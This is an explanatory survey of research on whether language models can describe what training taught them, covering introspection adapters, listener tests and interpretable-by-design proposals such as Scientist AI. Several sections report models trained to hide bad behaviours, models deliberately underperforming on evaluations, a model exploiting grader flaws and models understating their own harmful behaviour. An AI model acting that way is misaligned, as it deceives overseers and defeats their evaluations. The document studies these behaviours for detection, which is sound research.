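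Very little has to change inside a model for it to describe what training taught it. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest rank possible, was enough, and that adding one fixed vector to the model's activations could reproduce the whole effect. This suggests that the same internal shift from training may make a model both more likely to make risky choices and more likely to describe itself as "risky".

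### A new game and invented rules

Models do much worse when the lesson is an unfamiliar procedure. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* (2026) trained two models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, to play a made-up game called Hot Square Capture. Each player has one piece on a four-by-four board and moves it one square at a time, but not diagonally. A player wins by capturing the other piece, but can only capture from a "hot" square. The hot squares form a checkerboard pattern. The models trained on positions and the best move in each, without seeing the rules, and had to answer with a move straight away.

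Both models learned to play, but when asked to explain a move or state the rules, they made up answers, such as that the square between the two pieces had to be hot. After training on chess puzzles, Llama also gave false reasons for its moves, and gpt-oss-20b gradually lost the ability to discuss chess coherently.

The researchers expected written reasoning to help. They trained both models again on the grid game with reinforcement learning, this time letting them reason in ordinary language before each move. The models learned the game, but what they wrote about the rules was incoherent or unreadable, and neither could state the rules afterwards. One kept writing that it didn't know the rules while it played well. The reward depended only on the move, so the models earned nothing extra for describing the rules correctly.

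In another task, a model had to look up two numbers in a table, add them, and find the total in a second table. Nobody told it to add. After training it often described this step correctly, but it was guessing: it had described the step about as often before training, because addition is the obvious thing to try.

Models can report a taste for risk but not the rules of a small game, for several possible reasons. A comment published with the study suggests that a model can learn a lesson as a trait of the character it plays or as a reflex. Its training text includes many cautious and reckless people, so "I take risks" easily sums up many risky choices. Moving from hot squares doesn't match any familiar type of person. The functions in *Connecting the Dots* were also procedures, but common ones that programmers write in a few characters.

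The training was also very narrow. Models that had learned to sort a list did notably worse when asked to insert one number into a sorted list. The grid game has only 480 positions, so a model could have memorised a move for each and had no rule to report. Its faithful answer would then have been that it remembered the moves. Model size probably matters as well. These two models have about 8 billion and 20 billion weights, and GPT-4 was consistently better than GPT-3.5 at naming hidden structure. A better experiment would train a leading model on boards of many sizes, with questions about both legal captures and best moves, and then ask it for the rules.

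### Knowledge of itself or of AI in general

A model's description of itself can be correct without containing anything specific to that model. If nearly all AI assistants give in to an insistent user on hard questions, a model can predict its own behaviour by describing the typical assistant. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested for this with twelve model set-ups from six developers and nine kinds of behaviour, such as lying under pressure or cheating on a task. To test giving in, for example, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each school subject when a user objected, then asked the model to predict these rates.

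They scored the predictions by correlation, where 1 means that predicted and actual rates rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no relation.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
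| Other models, each about itself, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Predictions improved when the model saw the questions, but not when it was asked about itself. Predictions from larger models were no more specific to the model. The only reliable effect of asking in the second person was that the answers became more flattering, with models putting their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points below those they gave for AI agents in general.

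In an earlier study by Binder and colleagues, by contrast, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could, even when the others had been trained on records of it. The models in that study had been trained to predict their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar also trained a model on a record of its own behaviour, which improved its predictions of that behaviour. But the training changed the behaviour too, so the predictions partly described how the model had behaved before that training.

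General knowledge cannot explain Vaugrante's result so easily, because the same model gave different ratings at different stages of training. This kind of comparison is more useful for finding out what a particular lesson taught a model, so a developer should ask the model the same question before and after the lesson and compare the answers. Even then, a model that has become generally hostile might describe itself in hostile terms without having examined itself.

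### Training a model to report its own changes

Models might report better with practice, but practice needs correct answers, and normally nobody knows exactly what a model has learned. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, got round this by making thousands of models whose lessons they had chosen themselves. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, has four steps:

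1. Choose a topic, such as the basketball league NBA, and have a language model write answers as a fan of that topic.
2. Train a small LoRA correction on those answers, so that the original model mentions basketball when a message begins with a secret code and behaves normally otherwise.
3. Repeat this for thousands of topics, which gives thousands of corrections with known descriptions.
4. Train one more LoRA module, the reporter, to work with all of them. The program attaches it to one altered model at a time, asks "What topic were you trained on?", and adjusts only the reporter to make the right answer more likely.

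The researchers trained the reporter on 4,660 altered models and tested it on 100 others with new topics. Its answers for a model with 4 billion weights averaged 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 5. Without the reporter, the altered models' own answers scored 1.21, and another AI that guessed the topic from their replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The reporter did nearly as well when the secret signal was an invisible character instead of a code.

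A second reporter learned to recover the headline behind 100 invented news stories, and scored 4.22. But each reporter had learned to answer only one kind of question about one kind of change. When Goel and colleagues swapped the two, each scored about 1.2 on the other's task, hardly better than using no reporter.

The reporters also failed to say when a behaviour would appear. When trained to name the secret code instead of the topic, they got none of 100 test cases right in any of the five models tested. Goel and colleagues suggest that this may be harder in principle, because a model can recognise a code without being able to work backwards to it. This is a serious gap if the aim is to recover rules, since a rule such as "capture only from a hot square" consists mostly of a condition.

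### Reports on unfamiliar behaviour

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, widened the training by making hundreds of altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B in eight categories, including odd verbal habits, harmful and harmless roles, and behaviours that appear only after a trigger. One version always recommended the cheapest house, and another added mistakes when asked to correct spelling. The adapter learned to give first-person descriptions such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead".

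They then trained the adapter again to discourage invented reports. The adapter described altered models it hadn't trained on, and a language model scored each description from 1 to 10 for accuracy. The training then made descriptions that scored 7 or higher more likely than ones that scored at least two points lower.

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden bad behaviours, which other researchers had trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It found the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. The adapter described the right behaviour at least occasionally for 50 of the 56 models.

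The adapter was less good at finding what several behaviours had in common. One model had learned 52 ways to exploit the flaws of an automatic grader. With the adapter, it reported 16 of them, up from 2, but never mentioned trying to please the grader. The equivalent for a learned rule would be listing many correct moves without stating the principle behind them.

Larger models and more varied training both made reports more accurate. Within one model family, the share of correct reports on new behaviours of familiar kinds rose from 38% at 0.6 billion weights to 77% at 14 billion. Without an adapter, it stayed below 10%. Training on seven categories instead of one raised the share from 21% to 64%. On AuditBench, however, adding categories stopped helping at five, with only 10% of answers correct.

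False reports are the main weakness. When Shenoy and colleagues attached the adapter to a model without any of the planted behaviours, it often "confessed" to one from its training. In one test, they used two models that deliberately underperformed on evaluations. The adapter reported something of the sort in 33.0% of its answers about them, but also in 15.8% of its answers about models that did nothing similar. A single report is therefore only about 2.1 times as likely to come from a guilty model. If one model in 20 underperforms deliberately, Bayes' rule gives:

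new odds = (1/19) × (33.0/15.8) = 0.11

The probability is about 10%, up from 5%. An inspector should ask the model many times and compare its rate of reports with the rate for models known to be innocent.

### Unplanned changes and new training data

Developers mostly worry about changes that nobody planned. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 published models that other people had fine-tuned for their own purposes. They measured whether each model had become more or less likely than its original to help with harmful requests, and trained adapters to report the change. Their adapter design, DAIA, processes the original model's internal activity and the change due to fine-tuning as separate inputs, whereas the standard adapter receives neither on its own.

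The table shows how often each method correctly reported "safer", "unchanged" or "riskier" for models it had not been trained on. All the models are based on Qwen3-14B. The probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and cannot produce sentences.

| Method | Familiar categories of harm | New categories of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest training answer | 64.6% | 48.4% |
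| Probe | 66.4% | 45.0% |
| Standard adapter | 71.6% | 47.0% |
| DAIA | 72.6% | 56.3% |

These gains over a method that ignores the model altogether are small, and the probe had the best average score when the models were familiar and the categories were new. The adapters are more useful for their written reports. In every setting, both described what had changed much better than the fine-tuned models did when asked directly.

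Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, identified memorisation as one reason adapters generalise poorly. An adapter trained with the standard method memorised its 520 training models within about 300 steps. The researchers used little compute to make extra models by averaging the weights of two existing ones, which tends to produce a model with some of both behaviours. They paired each new model with a combined description. When three-quarters of the training models were made this way, the share of correct answers on AuditBench rose by 4.7 points, from about 15% to 20%. On the hardest group of models, it rose by less than half a point. Averaging can only mix behaviours already in the collection, so it cannot replace more varied examples.

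None of these studies trained a reporter on models that had learned a new procedure, such as the grid game. The method would suit such procedures, since a developer could invent hundreds of small games, train a model on each, and teach a reporter to state the rules. But the failure to report secret codes is reason to doubt this would work without larger models or some way for the reporter to reason before answering.

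### Testing a statement

A model's statement of its rule should let an inspector predict what the model will do in new cases. Suppose the stated rule is to accept strings containing "cat" and a digit. The inspector can predict the model's answers to strings with "CAT", "cats" or the Spanish "gato", and then check them. If the model accepts "gato", the statement is incomplete. The inspector should include cases that the model gets wrong, since a faithful statement of a flawed rule will also predict the errors.

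No number of test cases can prove that the statement is right. Sherburn and colleagues give the example of a model that accepts any string containing "lizard" or the made-up word "zyrpluk". The statement "contains the word 'lizard'" would match the model's behavior until a test included a string with "zyrpluk" but not "lizard".

Another test is to give the statement, and nothing else, to a learner that has not had the training. This comes closer to the definition of articulable knowledge, because it measures what someone else can do with the statement. An untrained copy of the model is a convenient listener. Suppose the trained model scores 95% on a two-choice task, the untrained copy scores 50%, and the copy scores 70% when it has the stated rule in its context. The share of the training gain that the statement carries is:

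(70 − 50) / (95 − 50) = 44%

The statement may leave out the other 56%, or the copy may have trouble applying what it was told. To find out which, a researcher can give the copy a correct rule written by a person. If the copy still scores only 70%, the problem is in how it applies the rule.

The copy should also take the test with an irrelevant statement, because Zhao and colleagues found that agents sometimes did nearly as well with meaningless symbols in place of their notes. If the irrelevant statement raised the baseline score to 55%, the share carried would fall to 15/40, or 38%.

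A high share shows that the statement is useful, but the statement may still be unfaithful to what the model learned. A model might sort X-rays by a mark that one hospital prints on them, yet give the textbook signs of a tumour when asked for its rule. The textbook rule would still help the copy a lot. A researcher can catch this by comparing the copy's answers with the trained model's, including its mistakes, instead of with the correct answers. Chopra's students passed this kind of test because they shared many of their own teachers' errors.

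The model must also write its statement before it sees the test questions. Otherwise, according to a comment on the grid-game study, it could write "I will output X" and the copy would follow. Another comment recommends using a different model as the listener, because closely related models can pass on habits through text that looks meaningless to people. The commenters also propose turning the test into a training method. A model would learn a set of tasks, then practise writing instructions for an untrained copy, with the copy's score as the reward. This would reward instructions for being useful, not for being faithful, so the developer would still need to check that they were faithful.

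### New words for learned concepts

Hewitt and colleagues used the listener test on a form of learning that changes almost nothing in the model. They added a made-up word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google language model, and used it in prompts such as "Give me a ___ answer". They paired each prompt with the kind of reply they wanted the word to stand for, such as a flattering one. Training adjusted only the new word's embedding, the list of numbers the model converts the word into before processing it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) proposed this method in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* and pointed out that the model behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt doesn't contain the new word, so it can't forget anything. However, each concept took 2,100 training examples.

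The researchers then asked Gemma what the word meant. They collected synonyms, and also put twelve open questions to the model, whose answers a second model condensed into one description. In what they call plug-in evaluation, they replaced the new word in the prompt with the description and measured how far the replies moved from Gemma's ordinary ones towards the training examples:

share of the gap closed = (score with description − ordinary score) / (training score − ordinary score)

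| What the word stood for | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering answers | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the descriptions worked almost as well as the trained words. But the description for wrong answers was an instruction to sound confused, leave sentences unfinished and sometimes reply with random characters, whereas the training examples were just incorrect answers. The description still scored 127% because gibberish is also incorrect. A further check, such as whether the replies were still fluent, would have revealed the difference.

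The second model may also have contributed. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that in the case of "like", it detected how often the word appeared in Gemma's answers, without Gemma describing the habit.

A description can also work for machines and mean nothing to people. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a word that stood for single-sentence answers, one suggestion was "lack". Although this looked like a mistake, asking for "a lack answer" cut the average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training replies averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed about 65% of the gap between them and the original replies. With another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cut the median reply from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such terms machine-only synonyms. A test with only machine listeners would count "lack" as a fairly good explanation, which is a reason to include a person.

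New words are most useful for concepts that have no name. One of Hewitt's stood for answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability, a quality that is hard to describe. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the trained word and 28% of the time with five examples in its context. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt's summary of the work, says that nobody yet knows under what conditions a model can describe what it has learned in this way.

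### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People can learn some things without anyone putting them into words. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero, a self-taught program that cannot produce text, for chess ideas that strong players did not already know. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can teach another and that helps with a task.

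To find candidates, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with worse lines it had searched but not chosen. They then looked for a pattern in its internal activity that was consistently stronger along the chosen line. They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, because these positions were likely to involve something it had learned late in training.

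This produced many patterns, most of them useless, so the researchers tested whether each could be taught. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time on positions illustrating the pattern. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. To separate the effect of learning the pattern from that of general practice, they trained a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6% of the patterns. For the rest, 50 rounds of training on a small set of examples taught the student as much as 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of ordinary self-play did.

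They then tested whether each remaining concept was new to people by comparing how easily it could be reconstructed from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in top human players' games. Concepts that weren't easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games were dropped, which eliminated 27.1% of those remaining. About 17 of every thousand candidates survived both tests.

Four of the world's best grandmasters, including former world champions, then took the student's place. They tried to find the best move in positions illustrating a concept, studied AlphaZero's choices in similar positions, and tried again with new positions. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves the second time. In one position, most players would capture a pawn or piece on the side of the board where the fighting was, but AlphaZero moved its queen back to regroup on the other side. The grandmasters' comments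 suggested that they understood such plans and didn't merely copy them.

Four people is a very small sample, and because their scores were compared with their own earlier ones, some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the task. Schut and colleagues also chose exceptional students, partly because they could work out an idea from examples without explanation, which avoided the need for new chess vocabulary. A club player shown the same positions might learn very little.

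By the definition of articulable knowledge, AlphaZero's concepts don't qualify, since it taught by showing and never by telling. But a grandmaster who has understood one can try to put it into words, and a researcher could then test those words as Chopra did, on players who have never seen the examples. ("Designs in which what is learned is written down from the start" covers systems that don't need this kind of translation.)

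## Designs in which what is learned is written down from the start

Getting a trained network to describe what it learned takes extra training, and the description may still be wrong. A developer could avoid this by building a learner that records what it learns as readable text or code and makes its predictions from that record. The programs in "Inferring a rule from a few examples" do this for one small task at a time, while other researchers have proposed doing it for a whole system. The proposals can be compared by where the system keeps what it learns, how it updates that knowledge, how much data it needs, and who can read the result.

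### A text that helps people predict

Suppose a company wants to forecast the coming years from a record of billions of past events, which is more than anyone could study. A network trained on the record will fit the past, but its forecasts also depend on assumptions that come from the details of its training. In *Learning the prior*, Paul Christiano (2020) argued that these assumptions are nothing like those of a sensible person who had studied the same record, so networks need too much data and can generalise in undesirable ways.

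Christiano's solution is to search for a text, z, that would let people predict the examples well without having studied them. It might contain a few forecasting methods, some background assumptions and estimates of important quantities. The search looks for the text with the highest score:

score = log P(z) + sum over all examples of log P(y given x and z)

Here x is a question and y is its correct answer. P(z) is how plausible a person finds the text z, and P(y given x and z) is the probability that a person who accepts the text would assign to the correct answer. The score is Bayes' rule written with logarithms, as in the number game, except that people supply both probabilities. They only have to consider one example at a time, and a computer adds up the results.

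Beth Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, explained a simplified version using photographs of dogs. In a labelled collection, every husky happens to be standing on snow. In a second, unlabelled collection, some huskies are on grass. The method has four steps:

1. People compare pairs of texts for plausibility and judge how well possible labels fit a photo, given a text. Two models learn to imitate these judgments.
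2. A program searches for the text with the highest score, and the developer keeps retraining the models on the kinds of text it finds.
3. People use the winning text to label a sample of photos from the second collection.
4. Another model learns to imitate those labels, then labels the rest of the second collection.

The model in the last step trains on the same kind of photo it is used on, so it doesn't have to guess how a lesson about snowy photos applies to grassy ones. People already decided this when they applied the text.

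The table gives an example with invented numbers and 50 labelled photos. The rule about white pixels fits the photos slightly better, perhaps because snow is easier to recognise than a breed.

| | "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" | "A photo shows a husky if its lower half is mostly white" |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility of the text | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Logarithm of the plausibility | −4.6 | −11.5 |
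| Probability given to the right label on each photo | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Sum of the logarithms over 50 photos | −5.3 | −2.6 |
| Score | −9.9 | −14.1 |

The description of the dog wins by 4.2, or odds of about 67 to 1. A learner that considered only the fit would have chosen the rule about white pixels and missed the huskies on grass.

The prior's advantage is fixed at 6.9 points, though, while the white-pixel rule gains about 0.054 points on every photo and is ahead by the 128th. Human judgment can therefore decide between rules that fit equally well, as they do in Barnes's example, but a small, steady advantage in fit will outweigh it over billions of examples. The search would then need to find a better text, such as the description of the dog with a note that "in this collection, huskies are usually on snow". This text should fit at least as well as the white-pixel rule, and a person would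 know to ignore the note when labelling photos from elsewhere.

### Objections to the readable text

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, asked in a comment whether it would be simpler to train a model to give an explanation with each prediction, and penalise explanations that sound suspicious. Barnes replied that nothing would force such an explanation to match the model's actual reasoning. Imitative generalization scores the text by how well people predict with it, so an irrelevant text would score badly.

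A more serious difficulty is that the text could be too long to read, since everything a network knows about images would fill an enormous document. Christiano imagined a library of perhaps trillions of words, which another model would produce one piece at a time. Two AI systems could then debate what the library implies about a question, quoting short passages to a human judge. He acknowledged that it was unclear whether debate would work at all, and in later comments he was less optimistic about compressing so much text. The text would have to work as well as a network's weights, and might have to look much like them.

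Barnes suggests using a network with written notes on its parts instead of plain text. Someone who couldn't see would find it almost impossible to label dogs from instructions about individual pixels. The task would be much easier with a network that had labelled detectors for floppy ears, tails and fluffy coats. A snow detector wrongly labelled "husky" would do just as well on the first collection, but a person could see that ears and tails had no effect on it and judge the label implausible. Barnes considers it an open question whether notes could ever make all of a network's knowledge usable.

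Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, worried that a long text chosen by a computer search might contain patterns that inform the network but mean nothing to people. Christiano replied that the text serves only to help a person predict, and that the model reading it learns to match the person's answers rather than the true answers. A pattern that people ignore should therefore have no effect.

This reply holds only if the model imitates people accurately even on very strange texts, but a search for high scores will tend to find texts on which it doesn't. Gemma's use of "lack" to mean a short answer shows that a word can affect a model in a way people wouldn't expect. The reply also fails if no person is involved. In *WorldLLM* (2025), one language model proposes theories that go into a second model's prompt to improve the second model's predictions, whether or not the theories are correct.

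Retraining the imitating models on strange texts takes more human judgments, which are expensive and may be poor. Ngo pointed out that people are bad at judging how plausible even simple statements are, and that a long text contains many claims that affect one another. Barnes answered that AI could help people, who would only need to judge whether a small change made the text more or less plausible. They could also defer to the network's assumptions where they thought those were better. Barnes was unsure how much of an obstacle this would be in practice.

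Barnes called the idea more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and no one has shown it working at the scale Christiano had in mind. The closest working systems are small, such as Ellis's number-game learner, which scores its rules in a similar way but uses a program instead of people to apply them. The proposal would look doubtful if people using the best text a search could find consistently predicted less accurately than an ordinary network, even on unfamiliar kinds of photo.

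### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would understand the world but have no goals of its own. The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the observations and assigns each a probability. An inference machine then uses the theories to calculate how likely an answer is to be true.

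The design is mainly for safety, but it also addresses a common reason for unfaithful explanations. An ordinary language model learns to continue text as a person might, so when asked for a reason, it may give one that a person would plausibly write. If its training data include the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", this shows only that someone wrote it, and the claim may be false.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating people's claims from plain factual statements in the training data. A step called contextualization turns most sentences into records of who claimed what, where and when. It reserves plain factual statements for direct measurements, completed calculations, proven results and hypotheses whose truth is unknown. A neural network called the Predictor then learns to estimate how probable a statement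 is, given other statements. When a quick estimate isn't good enough, an Explainer proposes intermediate statements for the Predictor to evaluate.

Suppose the question is whether a pump will fail this week, and the Explainer proposes that the pump has a worn seal. The Predictor gives this a probability of 0.7. It gives failure a probability of 0.9 if the seal is worn and 0.4 if it isn't:

chance of failure = (0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.4) = 0.75

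The system can show the statement about the seal along with its answer. An engineer who finds that the seal is fine can correct the estimate to 0.4. But the probabilities come from the Predictor's weights, which nobody can read. Scientist AI would therefore write down the steps of an argument, while much of the knowledge behind them would remain in a network.

The design also restricts learning on the job. Bengio and colleagues don't let the results of the Predictor's answers affect its training, so that it doesn't acquire goals. A developer could add new observations to the data and retrain the Predictor, but the Predictor couldn't learn to run a business by being rewarded for good decisions.

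Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, given certain assumptions about the training process and how rare such Predictors are. The Predictor could still make mistakes because of poor data or too little computing power. They list requirements for contextualization but do not provide a complete algorithm for it.

Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build the system. Nvidia donated computing power to LawZero in July 2026 to train and test the main components at scale (LawZero, 2026). In September, LawZero announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first use would be as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's action could cause harm and blocks the action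 if the risk is too high.

LawZero's *Research* also lists an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity during one sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. The models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. The experiment is relevant to whether models can report on themselves, but it doesn't test the Scientist AI design.

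A working version would have to pass at least two tests. About 80% of the statements it rates as 80% likely should turn out to be true, including in unfamiliar fields. Its answers should also get worse if someone replaces the Explainer's statements with irrelevant ones. If they don't, the answers don't depend on the statements, as with some of the agents' notes that Zhao and colleagues scrambled.

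### Turning a trained network into code

Another option is to let a network learn in the usual way and then convert what it learned into an ordinary program. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed this in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) as part of a plan for controlling powerful AI. People would specify what the program must and must not do, and an AI would look for a mathematical proof that the program complies. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but a simple program can check it, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

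Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues tried the conversion step in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024). Their system, MIPS, works on small recurrent networks, which read an input one item at a time and carry an internal state from each step to the next. Suppose such a network reads a string of zeros and ones and reports whether it has seen an odd number of ones. Its internal state might always be close to either −0.8 or 0.7. The system can rename these states 0 and 1 and record what happens for each combination:

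| Old state | Input | New state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

It then searches for a short formula that matches the table. Here the new state is 1 if the old state and the input differ, and 0 otherwise. This formula fits in one line of Python, and a person can see that it works for a string of any length.

MIPS produced correct programs for 32 of 62 simple tasks. GPT-4 solved 30 of the 62 by writing code, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not. GPT-4 is now an old model, so this comparison is weak evidence of which method is better today, but the results show that a program can recover some rules from a network's weights without learning from any human code.

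Friedman, Wettig and Chen's *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) trains a small transformer whose parts can only perform operations that have a direct equivalent in code. A program can then translate the trained network into Python automatically, so no one has to search the network for a hidden rule. The paper demonstrates the method on problems such as sorting short lists and some simple language tasks.

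Barnes compares imitative generalization with a related proposal called Microscope AI, in which researchers would examine what a network has learned and use the insights themselves, without ever deploying the network. OpenAI's Microscope website shows images of what individual neurons respond to, and Barnes reports that the team behind it learned a lot about dog breeds by using it. So people can learn from a network's internal features even when nobody has turned them into code.

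The networks that researchers have fully converted into programs are all tiny compared with a modern language model. It is also hard to specify what some programs should do. A computer can prove that a program always sorts a list correctly because a correctly sorted list has an exact definition, but there is no such definition for "this photo shows a husky", and a proof about the code can't provide one. Conversion would also achieve very little if the shortest accurate program for an everyday skill were about as long as the network's list of weights.

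### Proposals based on human learning

Pat Langley's list of six features of human learning is a set of requirements rather than a design. Langley names four existing systems that meet them, all from outside mainstream neural network research. Three of them are Prodigy (1990), which learns rules for planning from records of its earlier plans, SAGE (2015), which learns concepts about relations by analogy, and MIL (2018), which learns logical rules for visual categories.

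The fourth, Douglas Fisher's Cobweb (1987), is the easiest to follow. It sorts cases into a tree of categories and records how common each feature is in each one, such as 11 of 12 members having feathers. For each new animal, Cobweb tries adding it to an existing category, starting a new one, merging two or splitting one, and keeps whichever option makes the animals' features easiest to predict. Merging and splitting let it partly recover from an unhelpful order of examples. It learns from one case at a time without going back over old ones, and a person can read the categories as lists of frequencies.

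Cobweb had all three properties on a small scale decades ago, but only because someone had already described each animal by a short list of features. In a talk on the same subject, Langley claimed more cautiously that five such systems pass most of the tests. A system without separate mental structures that learned as quickly and incrementally as people do would count against the list. Language models are a partial example because they can learn from a few cases in the context, but only after an enormous amount of pretraining.

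In *The 'Explanation Hypothesis' in General Self-Supervised Learning*, Thórisson (2021) makes the stronger claim that a general learner without a teacher has to explain things to itself. The world is too large to observe all at once, so the learner gains knowledge in pieces, and many of its first ideas will be wrong or contradict one another. To improve them, it must pick out individual ideas, compare them and find reasons to prefer one. Thórisson considers this a form of explanation.

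Neural networks challenge Thórisson's account because they learn without writing down what they learn. He replied in 2021 that none yet learned cumulatively, because developers trained each network all at once and then switched learning off. Since then, networks in experiments such as Shenfeld's have learned short series of skills without forgetting much, but nobody has shown this over a lifetime of varied tasks. Agents that keep written notes fit Thórisson's account better because they can compare and correct individual notes.

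Thórisson's definition is so broad that a rabbit finding its way through a forest also explains things to itself, although it can't explain anything to others. A learner could therefore satisfy the definition without being able to put what it knows into words. The breadth also makes the claim difficult to test, because a critic would first need to agree with Thórisson on how to recognise internal explanation, then find a general learner that did without it. Thórisson's own system, AERA, builds networks of causes and effects from experience and has worked on tasks involving people and robots.

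Stefik and Price (2024), in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, propose that machines learn in the order that children do. A robot would start with a few innate abilities, learn about objects by handling them, then learn to imitate, play and eventually talk. To illustrate what children gain from this, they describe a toddler who sees his father struggling with an armful of parcels and opens the cupboard door for him. To do the same, a robot would have to work out what the father wants and why he can't manage it alone.

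Stefik and Price also describe an early captioning system that labelled a statue as a man riding a horse down a street. People find the mistake funny because they know a real horse wouldn't stand still on a pedestal. Stefik and Price think machines need direct experience to acquire this kind of common sense.

On this approach, a learner would know a great deal before it could put any of it into words. The remaining gaps include gestures, speech, reading and writing, which it would need to explain itself. In 2024, Stefik and Price judged that such systems had not yet surpassed children younger than toddlers. If models trained only on text and pictures could handle unfamiliar household situations just as well, the case for this slow approach would be much weaker.

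### Comparing the proposals

The table compares the designs as their authors describe them. Only MIPS, Cobweb and AERA are working systems.

| Design | Where the knowledge is | How it changes | Data needed | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitative generalization | In a text or a network with notes | A new search improves the text | A large set of examples and many human judgments | People, perhaps with AI help |
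| Scientist AI | In a network, with written statements as evidence and reasons | Further training on an enlarged set of statements | Large amounts of text and other observations | People can read the statements but not the weights |
| MIPS | First in a network, then in code | Someone edits the code, or retrains and converts the network again | As much as the network needs | Programmers |
| Cobweb | In a tree of categories | Each new case adjusts the tree | Few cases per category, with features already identified | Anyone who knows what the features mean |
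| AERA | In many small models of cause and effect | The system adds, corrects and deletes models as it learns | Continuous experience | Specialists |
| Stefik and Price's robots | In skills and models built up from experience | Continuous practice and contact with people | Something like a childhood | Others, once the robot can communicate |

None of these designs combines easily read knowledge, frequent updates and the ability to work from raw images or ordinary text. Cobweb comes closest, but people must still do the difficult job of finding the right features.

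### What readable knowledge costs

Critics argue that readable designs prevent a system from learning anything it can't put into words. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) looked for this drawback in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*. They gave four models one to five labelled photos from each of two to four categories, such as flower species, pet breeds or textures. The models had to classify a new photo in five ways: with no explanation, with an explanation in ordinary language, with a list of visible features, with if–then rules, or with statements in a formal logic.

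Accuracy fell steadily as the explanations became more formal, from 93.8% with no explanation to 90.1% with formal logic. Each condition had 416 trials, so the whole difference is about 15 answers. The models had little training in writing this kind of logic, and Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues suggest they need more. Models were more likely to be right when they identified features that distinguished the categories.

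GPT-4 also became less accurate on the wudsy task when it had to state its rule before labelling the objects. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues cite similar findings that models, like people, do worse on some tasks when they have to think step by step, because the models rely on rules that are too general and neglect the examples they are given.

Explanations can also help. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), asking language models for an explanation raised their accuracy on a graduate economics exam from 49% to 56%. Writing out the steps is useful when each step leads to the next, as in an economics problem, but a model can often recognise a flower without writing out steps. However, adding an irrelevant, misleading passage to the exam question lowered accuracy by about 12 points whether or not the model had to explain its answer.

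Neither experiment measures how storing knowledge in a readable form affects performance, because the models kept all their weights and only had to add an explanation to each answer. The handwriting experiment of Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum is more relevant, because its learner recognised characters using written programs and still made fewer mistakes than the neural networks. GPT-5.6 Sol also did far better on ARC-AGI-3's public games with the Schema harness, in which it wrote each game's rules as a program, although second attempts account for part of that gain.

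Readable knowledge can also save data by letting a system learn from advice. The agent in *Language and Experience* (2025) writes its theories of a video game as programs and updates their probabilities using both its own play and what others tell it:

P(theory | play and advice) ∝ P(theory) × P(play | theory) × P(advice | theory)

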